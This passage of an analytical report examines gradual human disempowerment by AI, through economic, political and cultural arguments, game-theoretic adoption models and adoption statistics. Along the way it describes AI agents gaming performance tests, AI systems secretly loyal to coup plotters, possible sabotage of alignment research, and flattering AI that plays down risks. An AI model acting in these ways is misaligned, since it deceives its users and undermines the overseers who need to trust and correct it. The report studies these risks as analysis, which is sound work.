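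*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI displaces people from culture: it makes the works, chooses which works people see, and replaces the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers culture a more dangerous system than the economy or the state because people who lose a job know it, while people whose values have shifted simply want different things and may not notice the loss.

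If AI changes what people want, they may not object in time. The claim is also hard to test, because people's contentment would count as evidence that AI had captured them. Sahoo proposes tracking measures such as the share of popular works that people create and how much they talk to one another compared with AI. These would show how far AI had entered a culture, but not whether people were worse off, since novels and television also changed what people wanted.

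*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic, because people would still be the customers. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were doing well. That seems plausible for harms that show up quickly and affect some people more than others. Copying would help much less with a slow change that affected everybody, since there would be nobody unaffected to compare with. Customers are also a weaker check if the content they buy shapes what they want to buy next.

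### Remedies that shift the burden

People usually expect economies, states and cultures to restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Their main example of a remedy that backfires is redistribution. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen a monthly income. Nobody starves, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them for money and so has less reason to listen to them. Someone thinking of joining a protest may worry about losing next month's payment.

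Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over government makes it depend more on their beliefs, which AI content may be shaping.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people respond to a problem in one system by relying on another. If he says people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says the state may stop responding to citizens, they turn to culture and democratic values, and if he raises doubts about culture, they suggest an economic or political fix. He finds each answer reasonable on its own, but thinks people overlook that AI weakens all three systems for the same reason.

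The risk that people lose their influence depends heavily on whether the economy, the state and culture fail independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing to protect people, and people lose their influence only if all three fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.3³, or about 3%. If one cause makes all three fail together, it is 30%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because AI reduces the need for people in all three systems, but they may change at different speeds. A government that still answers to voters could act while the economy was changing.

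The connections between economies, states and cultures can also work in people's favour. People start out with money, votes and broadly humane values, and could use each to defend the others. Kulveit and colleagues show that this protection can fail, but not that it usually would. Dependence on the state doesn't always make people obedient either. Pensioners, for example, often resist governments that try to cut their pensions.

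### Loyal advisers, and whom they would serve

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises much the same objection as Shulman did against Critch, that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time for them to agree on a response. It adds that agreement would be easier because perhaps only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. It is therefore hard, it argues, to see how presidents and chief executives would be disempowered unless their AI systems were misaligned. It roughly estimates this to be about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

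They also question whether handing over decisions is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they could. The challenge is fair, provided people can still take a decision back if they have misjudged the system.

In *Shell Games and Flinches*, published six months before the notes, Kulveit doubts that people will have loyal advisers in the form of powerful AI systems that faithfully represent them personally. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, so they decide whom those systems serve. A tax office's AI would serve the tax office, and a citizen with a grievance against the office might have only a weaker assistant from a company that needs the government's goodwill. Weaker AI systems will already have changed these institutions by the time they build superintelligent ones.

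This answer is persuasive for ordinary citizens but less so for leaders, who could commission their own advisers. Leaders do face limits, since a chief executive who sacrificed too much profit to keep people in charge would soon be replaced by someone who didn't. Still, Kulveit's answer gives more reason to expect a future in which a small group holds most of the power than one in which nobody does.

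Duvenaud, one of his co-authors, partly concedes the point. He accepts that AI agents aligned to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment themselves, an argument he credits to Ryan Greenblatt and others. The timing remains in dispute, since their help would be of little use if it arrived after people had lost the power to act on it.

According to the notes, the theory is most distinctive if AI systems are somewhat misaligned, meaning they don't seek power but aren't fully truthful or devoted to their users. This state might not last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment for years and would either make real progress or turn out to be sabotaging the work. If they were sabotaging it, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI systems that seek power.

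In one attempt to build the most convincing version of the theory, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell more of it. Owners who let their AI systems pursue the systems' own goals gain an edge over other people, and come to believe that this is acceptable or even admirable. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected.

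The first step has some experimental support, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a candid one. The later steps are speculative. They require most people to adopt beliefs that cause humanity to lose its influence, and to keep them while honest advisers are still available.

### Coups and propaganda as faster routes

A small group might seize power before people's influence fades. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even one person could stage a coup with advanced AI, including in an established democracy. Plotters have always needed human supporters, such as officers to give orders and soldiers to follow them. A leader who replaced those people with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need anyone's support. The heads of AI projects could also build systems that seemed trustworthy but were secretly loyal to them.

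A coup using military AI seems a likelier way for most people to lose their influence than a gradual loss that nobody directs, because it could happen quickly and someone would have an obvious motive to try it. Propaganda has similar advantages over slow cultural change, since a government or company can aim it at a particular election. Critics of *The Intelligence Curse* have objected on these grounds that lost economic power is too weak and slow to be the main concern. Which threat is greater affects what people should do, because guarding against a coup means controlling who commands military AI, while guarding against the loss of economic power means spreading income and ownership.

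A gradual loss of human influence can make a sudden takeover easier. A government that automates its army to save money removes the soldiers who might have refused to join a coup. Citizens who no longer pay taxes or staff the ministries have less leverage to resist one. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment raises the risk of coups. Slow pressures can also take effect suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars rapidly changed the states that fought them.

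After a successful coup, a few people give the orders and AI systems carry them out, so it isn't an AI takeover. Most citizens might find it no better than rule by machines, and protecting those few people from disempowerment would not help anyone else.

### Whether liberal institutions could adapt

Goldstein and Salib think that critics of this kind repeat a mistake made by Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. He saw real problems, including low wages and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee how democracies would respond. Voters demanded welfare states, and wages rose far above the levels of his day. If AI destroyed most jobs, a large majority would lose out, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to vote for redistribution. People would then have money to spend, so they would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would keep making what people wanted.

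They also draw on selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs. A dictator can buy the loyalty of a few generals with cars and houses. A leader who needs the votes of half the country can't afford that, and gets more support for the money from roads, schools and clean air. On this theory, leaders have reason to provide these things even if the voters don't work, as long as the voters can remove them.

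Much therefore depends on why powerful people tolerate elections. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because voters then set taxes. In this account, democracy depends partly on the threat of revolt, and automated police and armies could remove that threat.

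Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the powerful would then lose this reason to share. They answer that new technology may also give ordinary citizens cheap and destructive weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand redistribution too. But a society in which leaders behave because anyone might build a terrible weapon is dangerous in other ways, and AI agents that bargain for themselves would do little to keep people from losing influence to AI.

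A better argument for optimism is that elections could outlast the conditions that produced them, because taking the vote away from people who already have it requires broad consent or a coup. Perhaps they would last long enough for voters to spread ownership of AI and limit who commands automated forces. The history of the welfare state can't show how long elections would last without those conditions, because it grew up while factories still needed workers and armies still needed recruits.

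## Why each actor adopts AI even when all would prefer restraint

Voters and owners can protect their influence only if they slow AI adoption while they still have the power to do so. But each company, office or household usually decides for itself whether to start using AI for a task. Each may do better by adopting AI whatever the others do, even when all of them would be better off if nobody adopted it.

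Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both confess, each serves two. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both confess, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known collective-action problem, a situation in which each actor's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would.

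### When adoption goes further than anyone wants

Suppose *N* similar insurers each decide whether to let AI settle their claims. An insurer that adopts gains *b*. Its adoption also costs people some influence, for example because fewer of them know how to judge a claim and regulators have fewer independent experts to call on. Let *h* be the value of that loss to the whole group. If it falls evenly on all the insurers, each bears *h*/*N*, and an insurer adopts when

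*b* > *h*/*N*.

If all of them adopt, each gains *b* but bears *N* shares of *h*/*N*, for a total of *h*. They are all worse off when *h* > *b*. So whenever *b* lies between *h*/*N* and *h*, each actor adopts even though all would be better off if none did.

With ten insurers, a gain of 3 and a group loss of 12, each adoption costs every insurer 1.2:

| Other insurers that adopt | Result for an insurer that holds back | Result for an insurer that adopts |
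|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.8 |
| 5 | −6 | −4.2 |
| 9 | −10.8 | −9 |

In every row, an actor does better by 1.8 if it adopts, so all ten adopt and each ends up at −9, although each would have stayed at zero if none had adopted.

With only three insurers, each would bear 4 of the 12, more than the 3 it would gain, so none would adopt. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, credits this point to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a member's share of a common benefit shrinks as the group grows, so large groups have to compel their members to contribute. But having few actors helps only if they bear the loss themselves. If the loss of influence falls mainly on customers and staff, three insurers have little more reason to hold back than thirty would.

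Restraint is also easier when the same actors face one another repeatedly. If the ten insurers faced this choice every year, and each promised to adopt as soon as anyone else did, an insurer that adopted first would gain 1.8 a year until the others noticed and then lose 9 a year. In theory this is a strong deterrent, but the insurers would have to know what goes on inside one another's claims departments, and the punishment would hurt everyone who took part. The threat would also deter less if the savings came at once and the loss of influence came ten years later.

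Spreading the harm evenly is a simplification, because people might lose their influence all at once, say when too few companies still employ anyone who can train new adjusters. If everyone knew that the seventh adoption would make each insurer lose 12, the seventh insurer wouldn't adopt for a gain of 3. The insurers would race to be among the first six and then stop. Now suppose they all decide at the same time, and the number of adoptions that triggers this harm is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each adoption then has a one in ten chance of triggering it, so the adopter's expected loss is 1.2. This is the same as *h*/*N*, so the dilemma returns. Uncertainty about the limit can therefore do as much harm as having no limit, and in a gradual takeover the limit would be very uncertain.

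### Layoffs that cost every firm its customers

Economists have modeled the same dilemma for layoffs. The shared loss in their model is consumer demand rather than human influence, but the model can be used to identify precisely which remedies would change a firm's choice.

It describes an industry of *N* identical firms with *L* tasks each. A worker does a task for a wage *w*, and AI does it equally well at a cost of *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a fraction *η* of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore removes

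*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

from the industry's sales. Because the firms share those sales equally, the firm that automated loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. If switching a task to AI costs nothing extra, the firm's gain per task is

*s* − *ℓ*/*N*.

This is the earlier condition again, with *s* in place of *b* and *ℓ* in place of *h*.

For example, an industry might have ten firms with 100 tasks each. Each task costs 1 in wages or 0.6 with AI, so automating it saves *s* = 0.4. Displaced workers recover a quarter of their pay, and workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by *ℓ* = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, shared equally among the ten firms. A firm that automates alone saves 40 and loses 6 in sales, a gain of 34. Its nine rivals lose 54 between them, so the industry is 20 worse off. If all ten automate, each saves 40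 but loses 60 in sales, ending up 20 worse off. A firm that held out while the other nine automated would lose 54 instead of 20. Workers lose too, since they recover only part of their pay.

Even if all ten managers agreed that mass layoffs would ruin their market, each would still make 34 more by automating. Having fewer firms wouldn't help much with these numbers. Automation pays whenever the number of firms, *N*, is greater than *ℓ*/*s*, which is 1.5, so even two competitors would automate fully and only a monopolist would hold back.

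The all-or-nothing result depends on switching being free. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms automate only some of their tasks. The model represents this with a cost that grows with the square of the share automated, scaled by a constant *k*. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the industry's total profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, or zero if that is negative. When *k* is 1, firms in the example automate 34% of their tasks, though they would have done best to automate none, and each loses about 12.6.

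### Remedies for the layoff trap

The model tests six remedies by asking whether each one changes what a firm gains from automating one more task.

| Remedy | Effect on over-automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None | It adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None | The choice with the highest profit before tax also has the highest profit after it |
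| Retraining | Partial | Workers who recover more of their pay spend more, so *ℓ* falls |
| Shares for workers | Partial | Workers spend some of the profits, but much of that spending goes to rivals |
| Bargaining | Partial | Firms outside an agreement still ignore the losses they cause |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

In the example, if retraining raised the share of pay that displaced workers recover from a quarter to a half, *ℓ* would fall to 0.4 and full automation would leave profits unchanged. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, *ℓ* would turn negative. Automation would then bring rivals extra customers, and firms would automate too slowly. The economists consider this possible but note that workers displaced in the past have usually had large and lasting losses of earnings.

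Giving workers shares would not remove the incentive to automate. Even if the ten firms paid out all their profits to workers, each would take account of only about 0.21 of the 0.6 in sales lost when it automates a task, which is still less than the 0.4 it saves. No firm would voluntarily share its profits either, because it would bear the whole cost while its rivals received most of the extra spending.

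A pact among some of the firms can help a little. Seven of the ten would agree not to automate, because each task they automated would save 0.4 but cost the seven a combined 0.42. Each member would still lose 18 because the three outsiders would automate, compared with 20 if everyone did, while each outsider would gain 22. If one member left, the remaining six would no longer benefit from restraint, and all ten firms would automate and lose 20 each. A member that expected the pact to collapse would therefore stay. But a member that could automate secretly would gain 34, and rivals cannot easily see how a firm divides its work between people and machines. A tax authority could demand payroll and purchasing records, which is part of the case for the tax. In the example, the right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.54 per automated task, and no firm would automate at that rate.

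Ordinary market forces don't correct the problem in this model. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but they stop firms from automating only when workers earn little more than the machines cost. New firms make the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost demand. Better AI also makes it worse, because each firm hopes to use it to take customers from its rivals. Those gains cancel out when every firm buys the same machines.

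The result depends heavily on how much of the lost spending falls on the industry that caused it. Lorry drivers spend very little of their pay on haulage, so *λ* would be tiny for a single real industry, and most of the damage would fall on the rest of the economy. The economists argue that this makes the problem worse, because layoffs in one industry then reduce sales in all the others. A pact would therefore have to cover most of the economy. However, the model covers a single period and has no central bank to cut interest rates when demand falls. It also counts money rather than goods, so it understates how much consumers gain when better AI makes things cheaper. The model predicts that profits will fall during mass layoffs, but layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which this would be visible.

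The problem is similar when the loss is human influence, but a tax would be harder to apply. To set one, a government has to estimate the loss. It can estimate lost wages from payrolls, but nobody has comparable figures for lost influence. Firms also notice falling sales within months, while a loss of influence may never show up in their accounts.

### When the shared loss comes from misaligned AI

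*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models something closer to a gradual AI takeover, because misaligned AI causes the shared loss. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profits and a score of their own, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. The agents divert some capacity to the score. As they divert more across the economy, a common disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Investors know their own firm is exposed to this risk, but each treats its probability as beyond their control.

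Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. A higher risk of disaster, however, encourages diversion. Suppose a disaster would destroy half of output. If its probability rises from 1% to 20%, the share of profits that firms can expect to keep falls from 99.5% to 90%. Useful work is then worth about a tenth less to an agent, but passing the test is worth as much as before, so the agent diverts more capacity. With the same technology, the economy can settle at either low or high diversion, and fear of disaster helps to sustain the high level.

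In the version with one industry, firms invest too much in AI, and a small cut by all of them together would leave people better off. With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. In Pinter's example, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then do more useful work, and diversion falls overall. Firms therefore invest too little in AI for devices, and slowing that industry down would make things worse.

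Better verification has mixed effects. If every firm spends more on verifying what its agents do, useful AI work increases and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better, provided firms do it together. To roughly estimate the scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values of quantities that nobody has measured. Their answers implied little diversion and little added risk for now, but this is weak evidence because the models were guessing. An adoption can reduce the shared loss as well as add to it, so the sign of *h* has to be established for each industry.

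### How checking can die out

Verification can also disappear because the people who do it fall behind. Hila distinguishes five ways of using AI by how much of the thinking the person still does. In reflective augmentation, the person argues with the AI's answer and accepts only conclusions they could have justified themselves. In collaborative synthesis, the person and the AI revise a draft together over several rounds. In supervisory verification, the person checks every answer before using it, while in selective offloading they check only where a mistake would be serious. In instrumental delegation, the person accepts the answer unless something is obviously wrong.

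People move between these habits depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. Someone who cares mainly about output may start with light checks, find few mistakes and stop looking, so they notice even fewer. Fluent, confident answers speed this up because they look the same whether or not they are correct. A more cautious person may start by checking everything and later check only what matters. Hila also expects some people who value understanding to delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when errors appear.

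The dilemma arises when these people compete. Two consultants, for example, write reports for the same clients. If both check their work, clients get reliable reports and both consultants do well. If only one checks, the other produces twice as many reports and wins most of the business. If neither does, they are back to sharing the market, but with worse reports. In Hila's notation, the payoffs satisfy

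*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*,

where *T* goes to someone who delegates while the other checks, *R* to each when both check, *P* to each when neither does, and *S* to someone who checks alone.

These payoffs assume that clients can't tell checked reports from unchecked ones. A structural engineer whose bridges stand up may profit from a reputation for care, which gives the engineer a business reason to check. The danger is greatest in work where errors take years to surface or their consequences never reach the person who made them.

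Small differences between people can determine how far the habit spreads. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose that among ten auditors, the first stops checking unprompted, the second stops after seeing one colleague stop, the third after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth. Soon nobody checks. If the second auditor had waited to see two colleagues stop, only the first would have stopped. A manager comparing the two groups beforehand would hardly have noticed the difference.

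Hila describes three outcomes a society could settle into. In delegation lock-in, careful users give up checking because everyone else's speed puts them at a disadvantage. In stratified assurance, a lasting minority keeps checking, supported by local norms. In high-integrity provenance, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their claims come from, with audits and penalties. A small group whose members want the same result can establish such rules just by talking, because each member is better off following whatever standard the others follow. Talking isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each member still does better by breaking the agreement.

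People won't necessarily return to checking work when its quality falls. Hila measures the appeal of a way of working partly by the quality of its results divided by the effort it takes. If checked work takes two hours and is 98% accurate, it scores 0.49 per hour. Unchecked work that takes one hour and is 90% accurate scores 0.9. As unchecked errors spread into the sources that everyone relies on, the accuracy of unchecked work might fall to 60%, but it would still score 0.6 and people would still prefer it. People also benefit from using the same tools as everyone else, which makes unchecked work more attractive. The formula is a poor guide where one error can kill someone, as in calculating drug doses, where nobody would accept 60% accuracy to halve the time.

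*Cognitive Debt* (2026) calls society's ability to check AI output a public good. People who practise a skill can catch errors in shared knowledge and teach the next generation, which benefits many who never pay them for it. The paper's model also includes an arms race in which heavier AI use raises the standard everyone competes against, so each person keeps using AI heavily even though all would prefer to use less. The insurer whose last experienced adjusters have retired fits this account. The company saved their salaries, but the whole industry lost people who could have trained replacements or told a regulator what was going wrong.

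Both accounts are theoretical, and neither shows how quickly checking declines in practice. Hila thinks delegation lock-in could break down once errors multiply and buyers can no longer tell good work from bad. Whether people could then resume checking would depend on how many still knew how to do it.

### When it pays to go first

Firms may also hurry because they expect a first-mover advantage, the gain from adopting before their rivals. Early adopters do gain an advantage when they build something latecomers cannot buy, such as years of corrections from their own specialists or a base of customers who rarely switch. The economist Brian Arthur showed that an inferior technology can win through an early lead, because learning, large-scale production and the convenience of using what others use all favour whichever product gets ahead. The advantage is much weaker if every firm rents the same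 AI model from the same developer, because a latecomer starts with a better model and can copy what worked.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm: install an AI system now, run a small trial, or wait. Installing earns money immediately, but the firm can't recover the cost, and the system may capture only part of later improvements in AI. A firm that waits spends nothing but learns nothing. A trial costs a little and makes the firm better at using later AI systems.

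For example, a system might earn 100 a year at today's level of AI and cost 150 to install. Next year AI will be either no better or three times as good, with equal chances, and earnings will rise in proportion. A trial costs 10 and makes the firm 20% better at using AI. Ignoring interest and anything the firm learns from full use, the expected values over the two years are:

| Choice now | If the installed system captures 20% of later progress | If it captures 80% |
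|---|---|---|
| Install | 70 | 130 |
| Run a trial | 95 | 95 |
| Wait | 75 | 75 |

A firm that waits or runs a trial installs the system next year only if AI improves, so it avoids paying 150 for a system that wouldn't earn it back. Installing now is the best choice if the system can capture more than 45% of later progress. Faster progress can also be a reason to delay. If the good outcome were five times today's level instead of three, the value of the trial would rise by 120, while the value of installing now would rise by only 20 for a system that captures 20% of later progress.

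Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the model. Adding it can turn the choice to wait into another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms face the first column of the table, and a firm that installs alone takes customers worth 30 from the other. If both run trials, each gets 95. If one installs, it gets 100 and the other gets 65. If both install, neither gains customers and each gets 70. Installing is better whatever the other firm does, so both install immediately and each gets 25 less than if both had run trials. But if the customers were worth only 20, a firm that installed alone would get 90 instead of the 95 from a trial, and both would wait without any agreement.

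A firm that overestimates first-mover advantage can rush to adopt AI when there is no race, and its rivals may rush too because they see it hurrying. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) provides some evidence that firms can adopt AI too early. It compares companies that hired AI specialists in 2016 and 2017 with companies that did so later. The extra benefit from working in a field that was ready for AI was several times larger among the late adopters, and statistically significant only for them. The early hiring took place years before today's language models, and firms that hire early may differ from others in many ways. The finding is therefore a reason not to assume that adopting AI sooner is better, but it doesn't show how long to wait.

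Some restraint therefore costs firms nothing, and they need only good information to choose it. This restraint is limited because a firm that waits for a better system usually intends to install one. Still, during a trial the firm keeps the staff who can do the work without AI, which makes it cheaper to change its mind later.

### Why efficiency is easier to count than autonomy

Decision-makers may also adopt too much AI because their accounts show the savings but not the loss of autonomy, meaning the ability of a person, community or nation to survive and carry out its plans even when others are hostile. Some critics of economic thinking argue that economists generally overlook this kind of loss. Economists tend to study small changes under normal conditions, whereas autonomy matters most in the worst case. They also put prices on things so that people can trade one for another, which makes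 it hard to account for protections that work only if they are not for sale, such as a judge's integrity.

Trade between the United States and China is one example. American companies saved a great deal by moving manufacturing abroad, and each move made sense for the company that made it, but together the moves left even the American military's supply chains dependent on Chinese production. One defence of this trade is that it gives both countries more to lose from a war. Critics answer that the United States relies on China for industrial and military goods more than China relies on the United States.

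Economists can reasonably reply that their models can treat independence as insurance. Suppose an insurer would save £2 million a year by dismissing its adjusters, but there is a 5% chance each year that its AI supplier will fail or sharply raise prices, at a cost of £60 million. Keeping the adjusters is worth up to £3 million a year, which is more than the £2 million saving, so the company should keep them. Likewise, a government that wants domestic factories can pay for them directly. Economics can also address hostile behaviour, because game theory has a well-developed account of threats and promises.

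This reply shows that economists can count autonomy in principle, but the 5% is hard to estimate, and it depends on whether the insurer keeps its adjusters. A supplier that knows the insurer could manage without it has less reason to raise prices. The adjusters may therefore be most valuable in the years when nothing goes wrong, which is also when they look most wasteful. The critics are probably right that organisations undervalue autonomy for this reason, but their argument doesn't establish how much efficiency to give up for it. Without some estimate of that, people could use autonomy as an excuse to reject almost any new technology.

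### Whether people value shared influence enough

Adoption is a dilemma only if people value what they would lose. In the simple model, *h* is also what each actor loses if everyone adopts. So a person who gains £500 a year from using AI could ask whether they would give up that money to keep the influence that people would otherwise lose. If most people would rather have the money, widespread adoption gives them what they want, even if it ends in relative disempowerment.

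People's use of AI doesn't show whether they would prefer restraint. In a society of a million people, someone who valued human influence at £5,000 a year would still use AI, because their own adoption would cause only a millionth of the loss, which is worth half a penny to them. Someone who placed no value on that influence would use AI too. For the same reason, it isn't hypocritical to use AI every day and vote for a law that limits it. Better evidence would come from telling people what a limit on everyone's use, including their own, would cost and asking whether they would accept it.

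Existing research deals mostly with people's control over their own tasks. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which examines AI help in negotiations, notes that people weigh better results against a sense of control, and may want to hold an algorithm to account even when handing over the decision would serve the group better. But a person could want the last word in their own negotiation without caring whether humans collectively steer the economy. However, people also value rights that rarely make a difference to them personally. They have campaigned for the vote, for example, even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

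People also disagree about how likely they are to lose their influence if AI is adopted. If someone thinks the chance is 2%, giving up £500 a year to prevent it makes sense only if they value that influence at more than £25,000 a year. At 20%, the threshold falls to £2,500. Two people who care equally about human influence can therefore disagree about whether they are in a dilemma, and better evidence about the risk might do more to resolve this disagreement than an argument about values.

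Slowing AI adoption can be worthwhile even if not everyone prefers restraint, and in real societies some people probably don't. The owners of an AI company may gain far more from adoption than they lose in shared influence, and the successionists in Critch's 2024 account wouldn't mind losing that influence. An agreement that benefits everyone else would still have to compensate or overrule these people.

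## How much deciding has been handed to AI so far, and how fast

Most statistics about the spread of AI count its users. But a gradual takeover depends on how many consequential decisions AI makes without effective human review, and gradual disempowerment depends on how much of people's work AI does in their place. These quantities can differ widely. For example, one insurer might give all 100 of its employees a chatbot for drafting letters, while its adjusters still decide every claim. Another might let an AI system settle 90% of its claims, with only three of its 100 employees using it. The first insurer would have far more AI users, but only the second would have handed decisions to AI.

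Christiano's and Critch's scenarios require AI to make decisions. A system that drafts a million letters gains no authority if people read each one and change what they dislike. Gradual disempowerment, however, could advance far even if people still sign everything, because workers lose bargaining power once AI does the work employers used to pay them for. None of the scenarios depends directly on how many people use AI.

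Counting the decisions that nobody reviews isn't enough either, because some reviewers hardly look. Suppose an insurer's staff sign off on every AI decision but catch only 20% of the mistakes. The insurer then lets AI settle half the claims alone, and the staff use the time they save to catch 90% of the mistakes in the other half. If both halves contain equally many mistakes, the share that gets through falls from 80% to 55%. People now have more control over the results, even though the share of decisions without review has risen from zero to half.

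### Firms and workers that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In the latest results, 25.0% had, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%.

The trend is hard to read because the survey question keeps changing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*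 (Willison, 2026). The December figure is probably based on this newest wording, which may have changed some answers.

With that caveat, use has grown by about seven percentage points in a year, and at that pace half of American businesses would use AI by the middle of 2030. Use has grown faster among firms with at least 250 employees, from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Businesses' current use is also 2.3 points above what they predicted six months ago.

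Other researchers get very different numbers by using other sources or weighting firms differently. Gallup (2026) surveys employees, while Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data. TechInformed reports an Atlanta Fed estimate that weights firms by number of employees.

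| Who counts as a user | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup |
| US businesses that paid for an AI product or service | More than half | St. Louis Fed |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms that actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | TechInformed |

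These figures are compatible. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a bank with 50,000 employees and a bakery with two once each, and large firms are more likely to use AI. An executive may also know about a company-wide contract that a branch manager has never heard of, or may want the company to look modern. People can therefore cite accurate numbers to argue either that AI has barely arrived or that it is everywhere.

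### What AI does inside those firms

AI does much less of the work than the highest of these figures suggest. The executives in the four-country survey who used AI regularly averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two thirds of users relied on it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any.

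Employees also describe modest changes. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), a Gallup report from November, frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how hard they had to think. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

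The best evidence on how people's roles are changing comes from interviews. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. The companies used AI to speed up near-routine tasks, to predict what experts from other departments would say, and to help beginners work as if they had more experience. Wherever the companies deployed AI, workers moved from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service staff stopped talking to customers and began supervising a bot's conversations with them.

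Armstrong and Shah compare this to earlier automation, which moved machinists from operating a mill by hand to overseeing one that ran a computer program. Supervising can be a skilled job, as in a nuclear power station, or a tedious one in which people skim machine-written text all day. Armstrong and Shah found that employers had considerable freedom to choose between the two, and that automation had no consistent effect on the skills jobs required.

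The move into supervision could increase or reduce human influence. A supervisor who understands the work and can stop the machine may control more than a clerk who handles one file at a time. But in the insurance example from the start of this report, supervision was the stage just before the company let its system decide alone. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes two ways supervision can weaken, both from a paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and after long automation they may lose the skills that supervising requires. The interviews took place early in this process, at large employers that were mostly still experimenting, so they provide little evidence about how well the supervision will last.

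### When people let a chatbot decide

Outside work, people can hand a chatbot decisions about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

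They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly rated the potential for each, from none to severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes information up |
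| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

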